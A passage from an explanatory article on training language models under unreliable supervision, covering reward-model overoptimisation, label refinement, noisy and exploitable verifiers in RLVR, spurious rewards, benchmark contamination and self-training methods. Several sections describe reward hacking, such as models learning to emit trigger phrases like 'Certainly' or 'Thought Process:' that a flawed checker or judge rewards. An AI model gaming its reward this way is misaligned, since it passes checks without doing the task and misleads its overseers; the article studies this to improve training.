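reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β × ln *d*)

The original policy scores 0. The coefficient α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the harm offsets that rise. Both depend on the proxy.

For a best-of-n curve with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the slope, α − 2β*d*, reaches zero at *d* = α ÷ (2β) = 2.5. The gold score at that point is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25.

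| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten replies. After about 1,400, choosing from more replies makes the result worse, even though the proxy score of the chosen reply never falls.

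Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only for up to 1,000 replies, then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Selection causes part of the gap between the two scores. If the proxy's score is the true score plus unrelated noise, picking the replies with the highest proxy scores also favors replies whose noise happens to be high. When the true score and the noise are normally distributed and have equal variance, the true score still rises, but only half as much as the proxy's. Selection of this kind therefore doesn't explain why the true score falls, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to replies unlike any the proxy trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

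Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but it peaked at nearly the same distance. A KL penalty did not raise the policy's gold score at a given distance. It worked like stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

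In this design, the gold model's scores count as the truth by definition, even when they favor a wrong answer. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten replies to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes that scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes that scored 0.55, higher than the right answer. Gao and colleagues name this difference between the gold model's scores and what people want as the main limitation of their work, and their curves do not capture it.

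Later research has mostly extended these results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model, so the problem does not come from having one. The paper also points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the number of comparisons, so developers cannot use their formulas to predict how much additional human feedback would postpone the peak.

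### When demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable

The policies in that experiment had first learned from human demonstrations, and only the reward was flawed. Ye and colleagues made both stages unreliable. A small model wrote the demonstrations, as in the weak-to-strong design described earlier. A second copy of the small model learned to compare answers. Each of its training pairs contained a correct demonstration and a worse answer from an earlier stage of the first model's training.

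They tested three tasks with models of 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters:

| Task | What the student writes | How the researchers score it | Supervisor and student, in billions of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solutions to mathematics word problems | Final number | 2 and 7; 7 and 70 |
| BIRD | Database queries | Result of running the query | 2 and 70 |
| SaferPaca | Replies to instructions, including refusals of unsafe ones | GPT-4o's preference between the reply and a reference answer | 2 and 7 |

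Every student finetuned on the flawed demonstrations did better than its supervisor but remained well below its own ceiling. The standard next step is to train on comparisons to close the gap. When the comparisons were unreliable, DPO helped little or not at all, and further rounds sometimes lowered the score.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the small comparison model with an oracle that checked answers against the ground truth and always picked the better one. DPO then improved the mathematics students, including those that had started from flawed demonstrations, so DPO can work on a flawed student if the comparisons are good.

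Varying the strength of the KL penalty showed why unreliable comparisons are so damaging. With the oracle, a weaker penalty gave better results because the student could move further from its flawed starting point. With unreliable comparisons, a weak penalty led to overoptimisation and made the student worse. A strong penalty prevented this, but it also prevented the large changes the student needed to unlearn the mistakes in its demonstrations. Only a narrow range of settings improved the student, and only slightly.

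### Repairing the data instead of the model

Ye and colleagues proposed using the same comparisons to correct the demonstrations. Each round of their method, *iterative label refinement*, has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Finetune one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the questions in the half that it did not train on. On its own half, it might simply repeat the mistakes it had memorised.
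4. Ask the unreliable supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstrations that lost, starting with the comparisons in which the supervisor was most confident, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset.

A new student then trains on the revised dataset, starting again from the pretrained model. The cycle can repeat from there.

The comparisons do not have to be very accurate. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 200 pairs, the new one in 100 pairs and the old one in the other 100. A supervisor that picks correctly 60% of the time accepts 60 of the correct new answers and discards 40 of the correct old ones, a net gain of 20 correct demonstrations. Ye and colleagues' condition is that the supervisor is right more than half the time. That is enough when the new answers are right at least as often as the old ones, which is plausible because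 the students usually outperform their training data.

The next table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K with the smallest supervisor and a seven-billion-parameter student. Of the DPO variants for noisy comparisons, it includes the one that did best by the last round.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO adapted for noisy comparisons | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
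| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Label refinement's best round beat DPO's by 2.6 points, a modest gain but far larger than the uncertainty of about 0.3 points in DPO's first-round score. Label refinement also beat DPO in the other three settings, and on GSM8K its advantage was larger for the 70-billion-parameter student. The noise-adapted variant probably helped so little because it is designed for random flips, while a small model's mistakes are systematic.

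The unreliable comparisons were still essential. When the researchers replaced the same share of demonstrations without using the supervisor's comparisons, performance fell on every task. With oracle comparisons, the refined demonstrations approached or passed the accuracy of a model trained on ground truth.

A wrong comparison does less damage here than in DPO because it leaves only one wrong demonstration in the dataset. The next student trains on it as an ordinary label error among better examples. In DPO, the same policy trains on one comparison after another and keeps whatever it has learned from the wrong ones.

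### The study with human workers

Ye and colleagues compared the two methods again, using the hurried human demonstrations described earlier. The student was the 70-billion-parameter model, and both methods ran for two rounds. For each round of each method, workers also made 1,000 comparisons between replies, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each pair. Both methods used only comparisons in which the worker was at least moderately confident.

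Label refinement improved the student quickly and in both rounds. DPO with a strong KL penalty improved it slowly. DPO with a weak penalty improved it quickly at first, but the gains then levelled off.

DPO was therefore more useful with people than in the simulations. The researchers note that the human results most resemble the simulated case with unreliable demonstrations and reliable comparisons. Even in a hurry, people can apparently tell which of two replies to an everyday instruction is better. The study supports label refinement over DPO when the mistakes come from real people, but it doesn't reproduce the harder situation that motivates this research, where people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

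In both rounds, workers preferred the model's reply to the human one, with at least moderate confidence, on more than 20% of the questions. They chose the model's replies less often in the second round. Perhaps fewer of those replies were real improvements, or perhaps the replies had become too complex for workers to judge quickly. If the second explanation is right, the method loses its source of correction as the student improves.

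### When a program checks the answers

In mathematics and programming, software can often replace the human judge. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a checker compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs its code against a set of tests. In the usual algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each gets a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

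Checkers make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of these mistakes and their effects. A string-matching checker may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and incomplete tests may pass a faulty program. When the errors are random, their effect depends mainly on one number:

*J* = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of correct answers rejected

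*J* is the probability that a correct answer is rewarded minus the probability that a wrong answer is rewarded. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, only this difference affects whether training pushes the model toward correct or wrong answers. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, *J* is 0.6, and the training signal is on average 60% as strong as with a perfect checker.

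According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), noise mainly slows learning as long as *J* is above zero. At zero the model should drift without learning, and below zero it should get worse. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the boundary at zero.

Other results show that noise can lower final performance as well as delay learning. In one set of programming experiments that Gupta and Joshi tabulate, training with a checker whose *J* was 0.3 gave a final score of about 15 or 16, compared with 20.8 for a perfect checker. The loss was larger when most of the checker's errors were wrongly accepted answers. Models also differ in how much noise affects them. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model of about the same size collapsed when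 they flipped only 30%, even though *J* was 0.4.

The rule also assumes that errors don't depend on what the answer contains. In one test on math problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its *J* was about 0.5. If those errors were random, they would mostly make training slower. But some judges reliably approve any answer that begins with a stock phrase, and a policy can learn to produce that phrase.

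Egashira and colleagues planted such flaws in a checker for arithmetic problems. A model trained with a correct checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When it accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised an answer's chance of a reward and on how often the model produced the trigger before training, so a severe flaw can be harmless if the model never produces its trigger.

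The same thing happens without planted flaws. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language-model judge, and 94% of its outputs came to consist of "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues trained ten copies of a model on mathematics problems with another judge, and five collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers. These collapses are more extreme than the gradual overoptimisation shown in the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted.

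In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when the reward rises while correctness falls. They also show that what developers observe during training is, in general, not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. They propose auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, these partial audits reduced the accepted errors and increased correctness.

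If the error rates are known, developers can also adjust the rewards directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two corrections based on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Both improved training under artificial and real noise. These corrections depend on the error rates, which can change as the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi found that most remedies had been tested against only one kind of error.

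### Why do some models improve with random rewards?

If a coin toss decides whether each answer is rewarded, the checker accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the correct ones, so *J* is zero and the model should learn nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, a model its developers had specialised in mathematics. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by more than 20 points.

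| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The model started at 49.4%. Rewarding wrong answers may have helped for two reasons that don't apply to random rewards: many of the wrong answers were nearly right, and the model had to produce a readable final answer to earn any reward.

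Other models responded differently. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with the random and incorrect rewards.

The training algorithm, GRPO, explains part of this. It includes a *clipping* rule, which limits how much the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) can change in one round of training. With random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel on average. But once a probability has moved more than about 20% from its earlier value, clipping leaves a small net push back toward that value. If a token starts at a probability of 0.5, clipping pushes it back up when it falls below 0.4 and back down when it rises above 0.6. If it starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can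 push it back up but never down. Over many rounds, the model therefore becomes more likely to do what it was already likely to do.

When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved scores. Scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. With clipping, the size of the gain did not depend much on how often the rewards came. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and even 0.001 all eventually led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds.

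Making a model's usual behavior more frequent helps only if that behavior works. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 61% of the answers with code and 28% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Across all the rewards, problems on which the model switched from plain language to code accounted for 58% of the improvement.

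On this account, training elicits a useful habit from pretraining, and the reward's content hardly matters. Shao and colleagues tested this by encouraging code in other ways. Making the Qwen model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewards for correct format stopped helping the Qwen model when answers with code could not earn them. But rewards for wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 under that restriction, so code is not the whole explanation.

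### Did the model already know the answers?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that the Qwen models had seen the test questions during pretraining. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the MATH-500 question reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
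| MATH-500 question answered correctly from the first 60% | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Rest of the question reproduced exactly, newer test (LiveMathBench, May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Question answered correctly from the first 60%, newer test | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A model normally cannot solve a problem without seeing the end of it, so these figures are strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining text included much of MATH-500.

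The researchers then generated arithmetic expressions at random, so that no model could have memorised them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

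They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score was artificially low because the evaluation used a chat format the model had never trained on. Without that format, the model did much better even before reinforcement learning, and much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to that level.

The evidence for contamination of MATH-500 is convincing, but it does not rule out the other explanation. Besides being newer, the new problems are long calculations rather than word problems, and the reward for them gave partial credit for close answers. Writing code that the model can't run may help less on such problems. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar questions changed, which memorised answers would not explain. Their results on newer questions give some support to each explanation. On the 2024 edition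 of AIME, a mathematics competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Later research has not ruled out either explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which improved with incorrect rewards while Llama and OLMo did not. The paper attributes this to memorised answers, although the signs of memorisation were weaker than in Qwen2.5. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the memorisation explanation. It argues that researchers have found contamination only in evaluation sets such as MATH-500, and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are. The training questions may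 therefore be uncontaminated, but the disputed gains were measured on MATH-500, so memorised answers could still explain them.

Both sides agree that clipping strengthens whatever the model was already likely to produce, but they disagree about whether the strengthened output was a method or an answer. Shao and colleagues themselves write in the 2026 revision of their paper that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in capability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly distinguishes getting better at returning an answer from getting better at solving new problems.

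A model can improve on ground truth for reasons unrelated to its reward, even when the test answers are all correct and hidden from training, so a rising score does not show that it learned anything from the training signal. A control trained with random rewards helps to separate those gains from what the model learned from the reward. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, and training it with random rewards raised it by 21.4, so the information in the correct rewards accounts for perhaps 8 points. Comparing a weak supervisor's student with its own score before finetuning makes the same kind of correction.

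The Qwen model that reached 72.0% with 40% of its rewards flipped was the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, and it was tested on MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, that model could complete 21% of the questions word for word. Its score may therefore reflect its pretraining more than how well reinforcement learning tolerates a bad checker. The Llama model's collapse at a lower noise rate supports this interpretation.

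## Can a learner go further by training on its own answers?

A model can improve by training on its own answers only if something makes those answers better than the ones it would give directly. Otherwise it will at best strengthen its existing habits, as the Qwen models did with random rewards. Most methods therefore put a slower, more accurate process between the model and its training data:

1. Train the model on seed data.
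2. Use the model as part of a slower process to answer new questions, for example by calling it many times.
3. Train the model to give the resulting answers directly, in a single call.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the improved model, which should make the slower process better too.

The slower process can get its extra accuracy from several sources, and methods often combine them:

| Source | What the process does | When it fails |
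|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a hard question into easier ones | The easier answers are wrong, or the question doesn't split |
| Search | Tries several options and compares where they lead | The model misjudges where they lead |
| Voting | Picks the most common of many answers | A wrong answer is the most common |
| Consistency | Looks for answers that fit together | A set of wrong answers fits together just as well |
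| Outside check | Tests answers with a program, an answer key or another judge | The check passes wrong answers |

Iterative label refinement, described earlier, is a loop of this kind in which an unreliable supervisor provides the outside check. In the chess bootstrapping experiments, each model taught a larger one, so part of the gain came from the larger model's greater ability. The methods below train a model of fixed size, so any gain has to come from the training process.

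### Splitting hard questions into easier ones

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested *iterated amplification*, a loop based on decomposition, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They meant the method for tasks such as designing a transit system, where a person can't judge the whole result but can identify smaller questions that would help.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes experiments on five algorithmic tasks. The tasks have known solutions, but the researchers pretended not to know them.

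| Task | Typical question | How it splits |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after 32 repeats of the same shuffle? | Find where it is after 16 repeats, then after 16 more |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Find the values of those two, then combine them |
| Wildcard search | What is the total of a function over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first gap in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals |
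| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the best first step, then the distance from there |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point |

A hand-written program replaced the human expert, choosing the sub-questions and combining the answers. The researchers also trained a network to imitate the program, so they needed to consult the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. The program could look up basic facts, such as whether two points are linked, and these were always correct. The learner answered all the other sub-questions, at random at first, so its early training data contained many errors. These errors came from the learner itself, not from a flawed teacher.

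The shortest-path task shows how the learner improves. Suppose one-way links form two routes from A to F, one through B and D (A→B→D→F) and the other through C, E and G (A→C→E→G→F). In slightly simplified form, the program finds the distance from A to F as follows:

1. It checks whether A links directly to F, which it does not.
2. It gets two suggestions for the first step, here B and C. The learner supplies one, and the other comes either from the learner or from a random choice among A's neighbours. The program confirms that A links to both.
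3. It asks the learner how far each of them is from F. If the learner already knows these shorter distances, it answers 2 for B and 3 for C.
4. It chooses B and adds one step, which gives a distance of 3.

The learner then trains on the answer "3" until it can produce that answer directly. If another point, Z, links only to A, the program can find the distance from Z to F by getting A's distance from the learner and adding 1, without tracing the whole route again. But if the learner had wrongly put B at 4 steps from F, the program would have chosen C and recorded a distance of 4 for A. The answer for Z would then also be wrong until a later round corrected the error for B.

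The learner never trained on correct answers to the hard questions, but it did nearly as well on all five tasks as the same kind of network trained on ground truth. It was at most modestly slower and used about twice the computation per question. The comparison network needed tens of millions of correct examples. OpenAI describes the aim as matching ordinary supervised learning with less information, not surpassing it.

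Christiano and colleagues point out that these experiments can't show whether people can split up real problems this way. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, add that a network may be unable to learn the final answers even if every split is correct. For example, a small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in a single call, however good its training data. In general, a process whose number of calls grows exponentially can't be compressed into one call. An approximation can still be very useful, as it is in AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Its network learned from the results of searching ahead through possible moves, and it plays impressively by human standards, though not perfectly.

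### How errors build up

If an answer needs 16 independent sub-answers, each right 99% of the time, all 16 are right only about 85% of the time, since 0.99^16 ≈ 0.85. Errors build up in the same way over repeated rounds. Suppose each answer depends on two answers from the level below, and 99% of the answers on the first level are right:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
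| Answers with no error in any part | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |

Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the shuffling task. The program's answers at each level were slightly less accurate than the learner's answers one level below, because each of the program's answers depended on several of the learner's. The learner was always less accurate than the answers it trained on, so training did not remove the errors. The losses stayed small because the lowest level relied only on facts the program could look up, and accuracy there quickly approached 100%.

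Trying each of the 16 sub-questions three times and taking the majority answer can slow the build-up of errors. Each sub-answer is then right 99.97% of the time, and all 16 are right 99.5% of the time. Checking also helps. If a checker catches nine out of ten wrong sub-answers and the learner tries those again, all 16 are right about 98.4% of the time. Both calculations assume that repeated attempts fail independently, and three attempts are no better than one if the learner makes the same mistake every time.

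Errors on sub-questions do less harm when they occur together in the same problem. If the learner gets all 16 sub-questions wrong on one problem in a hundred and all 16 right on the others, it solves 99% of the problems instead of 85%. Some errors also don't affect the final answer. In the shortest-path example, the program would still choose B if the learner wrongly answered that C is 5 steps from F.

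Evans and colleagues expected training on the slower process's answers to be imperfect in general. They suggested using the fast model where it can be trusted and the slower process elsewhere. They proposed a project to test whether varying the amount of computation this way would make the method more robust, but left the work to other researchers.

### Can a model pick out its own best answers?

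An outside check is most useful when a model can produce good answers but can't tell which ones they are. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) measured this with a network trained on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. The network produced up to 50 candidate answers for each matrix. The researchers scored both the candidate the network rated most probable and the candidate closest to the truth. They counted an answer as correct if its error was below 1%.

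| Number of candidates | Network's own choice correct | Best candidate correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 19.5% | 43.1% |
| 25 | 19.3% | 53.2% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 60.4% |

Using a perfect checker to choose among 50 candidate answers would triple the accuracy, but choosing by the network's own confidence did not improve it at all. Training on the answers it was most confident in would therefore have left out most of the correct ones.

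Real checkers make mistakes, so Feng and colleagues also worked out how good one has to be. Their theorem covers a simple classifier with two classes and unlimited generated data. Training succeeds if the share of wrong labels before checking is below

limit = share of correct labels kept ÷ (share of correct labels kept + share of wrong labels kept)

When the share of wrong labels is below this limit, correct labels outnumber wrong ones after checking. The limit is 50% without a checker, because every label stays in the data, and 100% with an oracle, which keeps all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones. A checker that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones has a limit of 75%. If 600 out of 1,000 labels are wrong, that checker keeps 360 correct labels and 180 wrong ones, so two thirds of the remaining labels are correct.

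The limit depends on the ratio between the share of correct labels the checker keeps and the share of wrong ones it keeps, so a very strict checker can work well even if it discards most of the correct labels. If it keeps 9% of the correct labels and 1% of the wrong ones, the limit is 90%, but it needs much more data to start with.

In theory, a classifier goes from perfect accuracy to zero as the share of wrong labels passes the limit. Feng and colleagues call the perfect accuracy idealised because it requires unlimited data, but their larger experiments, on eigenvalues and on news summaries written by Llama-2, agreed with the general result. Models trained on unchecked output did worse than the model that produced it, even with more data. Researchers call this decline *model collapse*. Models trained on output selected by an imperfect checker could do better than the original model. A more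 capable model was not always a better checker, since Llama-3 was worse than Llama-2 at selecting among Llama-2's summaries.

*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) checked a model's solutions against an answer key. In each round, a small Gemma model from Google wrote ten solutions to every training problem in GSM8K, the set of mathematics word problems described earlier. The researchers discarded the wrong solutions and trained the next version of the model on 2,000 of the rest. They replaced the whole dataset each round, so the gains did not come from adding more data.

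| Round | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% |

After the first round, the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it solved hardly any new ones. Some of the improvement may be in formatting, because an answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly. The experiment also used the ground truth to choose which solutions to keep in the training data, so it shows what a model can do with perfect checking, but not how it would cope with unreliable supervision.

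### Training on the majority answer

When there is no answer key, a model's most common answer can serve as the label. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, describes a method in which a model answers each question many times and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer. The model trains on the test questions, though without their correct answers, so the test is not held out in the usual sense.

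An example shows how this can raise the average score while making some mistakes permanent. Suppose a model answers two questions:

| | Right answer | Most common wrong answer | Right answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 40% of attempts | 25% of attempts | Close to 100% |
| Question 2 | 30% of attempts | 45% of attempts | Close to 0% |

The model's average accuracy rises from 35% to about 50%. But it used to get the second question right in almost a third of its attempts, and now it almost never does. A vote among the original model's attempts would also have scored 50%, so training only let the model match that vote in a single attempt.

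*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the vote in each round. It proposes checking answers with an external tool before rewarding them, which can overturn a wrong majority. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reducing dozens of attempts to a single winning answer discards useful information about the others, and that the most common answer is often wrong on complex problems.

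More attempts at the second question would not help, because the model's most likely answer is wrong. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some errors in majority-vote labels generally cannot be identified or corrected without external supervision.

Training can still improve on the original vote if learning from one question helps with another. For example, a model may get better at algebra by training on questions where its majority answer is right, and then correct its majority answer on a question where it was wrong. The method is therefore more promising for a large set of related questions than for a single one.

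### When the labels repeat the model's own mistakes

A weak supervisor can correct a student when the two make different mistakes. In self-training, the same model is both supervisor and student, so the labels tend to be wrong where the model is wrong. In *SIMIT*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) measured this overlap in errors for several self-training methods in BAGEL-7B, a model that can both interpret and generate images.

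Their own method, SIMIT, tries to avoid the overlap by choosing the answer before creating the question's image. When the model receives a test question, it invents similar questions with their answers, then produces images to match. For example, it might choose "seven" as the answer to a counting question and then draw seven apples. The model doesn't have to solve the test question to produce a correct label. The label will still be wrong if the model draws six apples, so its accuracy depends on how well the model draws.

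For each method, the researchers calculated

δ = share of wrong labels where the model was wrong − share of wrong labels where the model was right

If δ is zero, label errors are equally common whether or not the model can answer the question. If δ is large and positive, the errors are concentrated on questions the model can't answer, where correct labels would help most.

| | SIMIT | Methods based on voting or self-judging |
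|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overall | 12% | 33% to 38% |
| δ, in percentage points | −6.5 | +22 to +79 |

SIMIT's labels were therefore more accurate overall and slightly more accurate on questions where the model had failed. Since the invented questions have no answer key, another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the labels without being told which method had produced them.

SIMIT correctly answered 14.4% of the questions that a vote among the original model's answers got wrong, compared with 9.3% for the best of the other methods. Both methods gave wrong answers to 2.0% of the questions that the vote had got right.

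Majority voting failed most clearly on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs. BAGEL often replied "unanswerable" to questions that had an answer. During training with TTRL, "unanswerable" won the vote in 99.2% of steps. In most steps, the attempts agreed so closely that the model had nothing to learn from. In the few steps that changed the model, 79.3% of the changes made "unanswerable" even more likely.

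SIMIT's gains are less even across tests than the averages make them look. A version that puts the invented examples in the prompt, without further training, improved scores by an average of 7.0% relative to the original scores across 17 tests, but almost half of that average came from a 53.9% improvement on one image-captioning test. The measurements of label errors are better evidence for why the method works.

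### Looking for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method that needs no labels from people, called *internal coherence maximization* (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that makes sense as a whole to a pretrained model. The search tries to maximise

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

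*Mutual predictability* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For each example, the researchers show the model all the other labelled examples and find the probability it gives to the remaining label. They then add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The number α sets how much predictability counts compared with contradictions.

Suppose the model has to label four claims as true or false:

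- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Under the rule against contradictions, the first two claims can't both be true, and neither can the last two. Labelling them false, true, false, true satisfies the rule and matches what the model has learned about harmlessness, so each label helps to predict the others. The reverse labelling also satisfies the rule, but the model assigns it a lower probability.

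Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually. It starts with eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search continues. It can also return to examples it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

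Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pretrained Llama models. The table gives percent accuracy with the reference labels and with ICM's labels:

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematics problem right? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 |
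| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 |

Each reference label for Alpaca came from one human annotator, while the test used the majority opinion of four. ICM therefore outperformed ordinary human labelling there, not ground truth.

The blog task is the closest to the problem that motivates this research, because people do it badly but the truth is known. Each pair contains one post by a man and one by a woman, based on the bloggers' self-reported gender. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test examples, compared with 50% for guessing. ICM reached about 80%, roughly the same as with correct labels, while prompting the model with the annotators' labels brought out much less of its ability. The researchers chose the task only to study abilities that pretrained models already have, not to make models better at guessing gender.

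This is evidence that a model can do better than people without learning from their mistakes. But the annotators were not experts, and a pretrained model was trained on far more writing than any of them has read. The task also doesn't involve a widely held false belief that the model might produce more readily than the truth.

Models did substantially better with ICM's labels than with correct labels that the researchers had randomly changed until both sets were equally accurate. This appears to conflict with the weak-to-strong experiments, where students did better with random errors than with a weak model's mistakes. Wen and colleagues, who ran the ICM comparison, suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors fall mostly on questions the model would have got wrong anyway, while random errors also fall on questions it would have got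 right. A weak supervisor's mistakes, like random ones, can teach the student errors that it would not have made itself.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats ICM, repeated self-labelling and debate, in which models argue for different answers, as ways of finding the set of answers with the highest joint probability under a pretrained model. This favours simple, consistent patterns over accidental ones. The information comes from pretraining, so these methods can only find patterns the model has already learned to recognise.

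Wen and colleagues showed this limit with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The model was told only to judge which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Anthropic lists long inputs as another limit, because the method must fit many labelled examples into a single prompt.

### Simpler methods and harder tests

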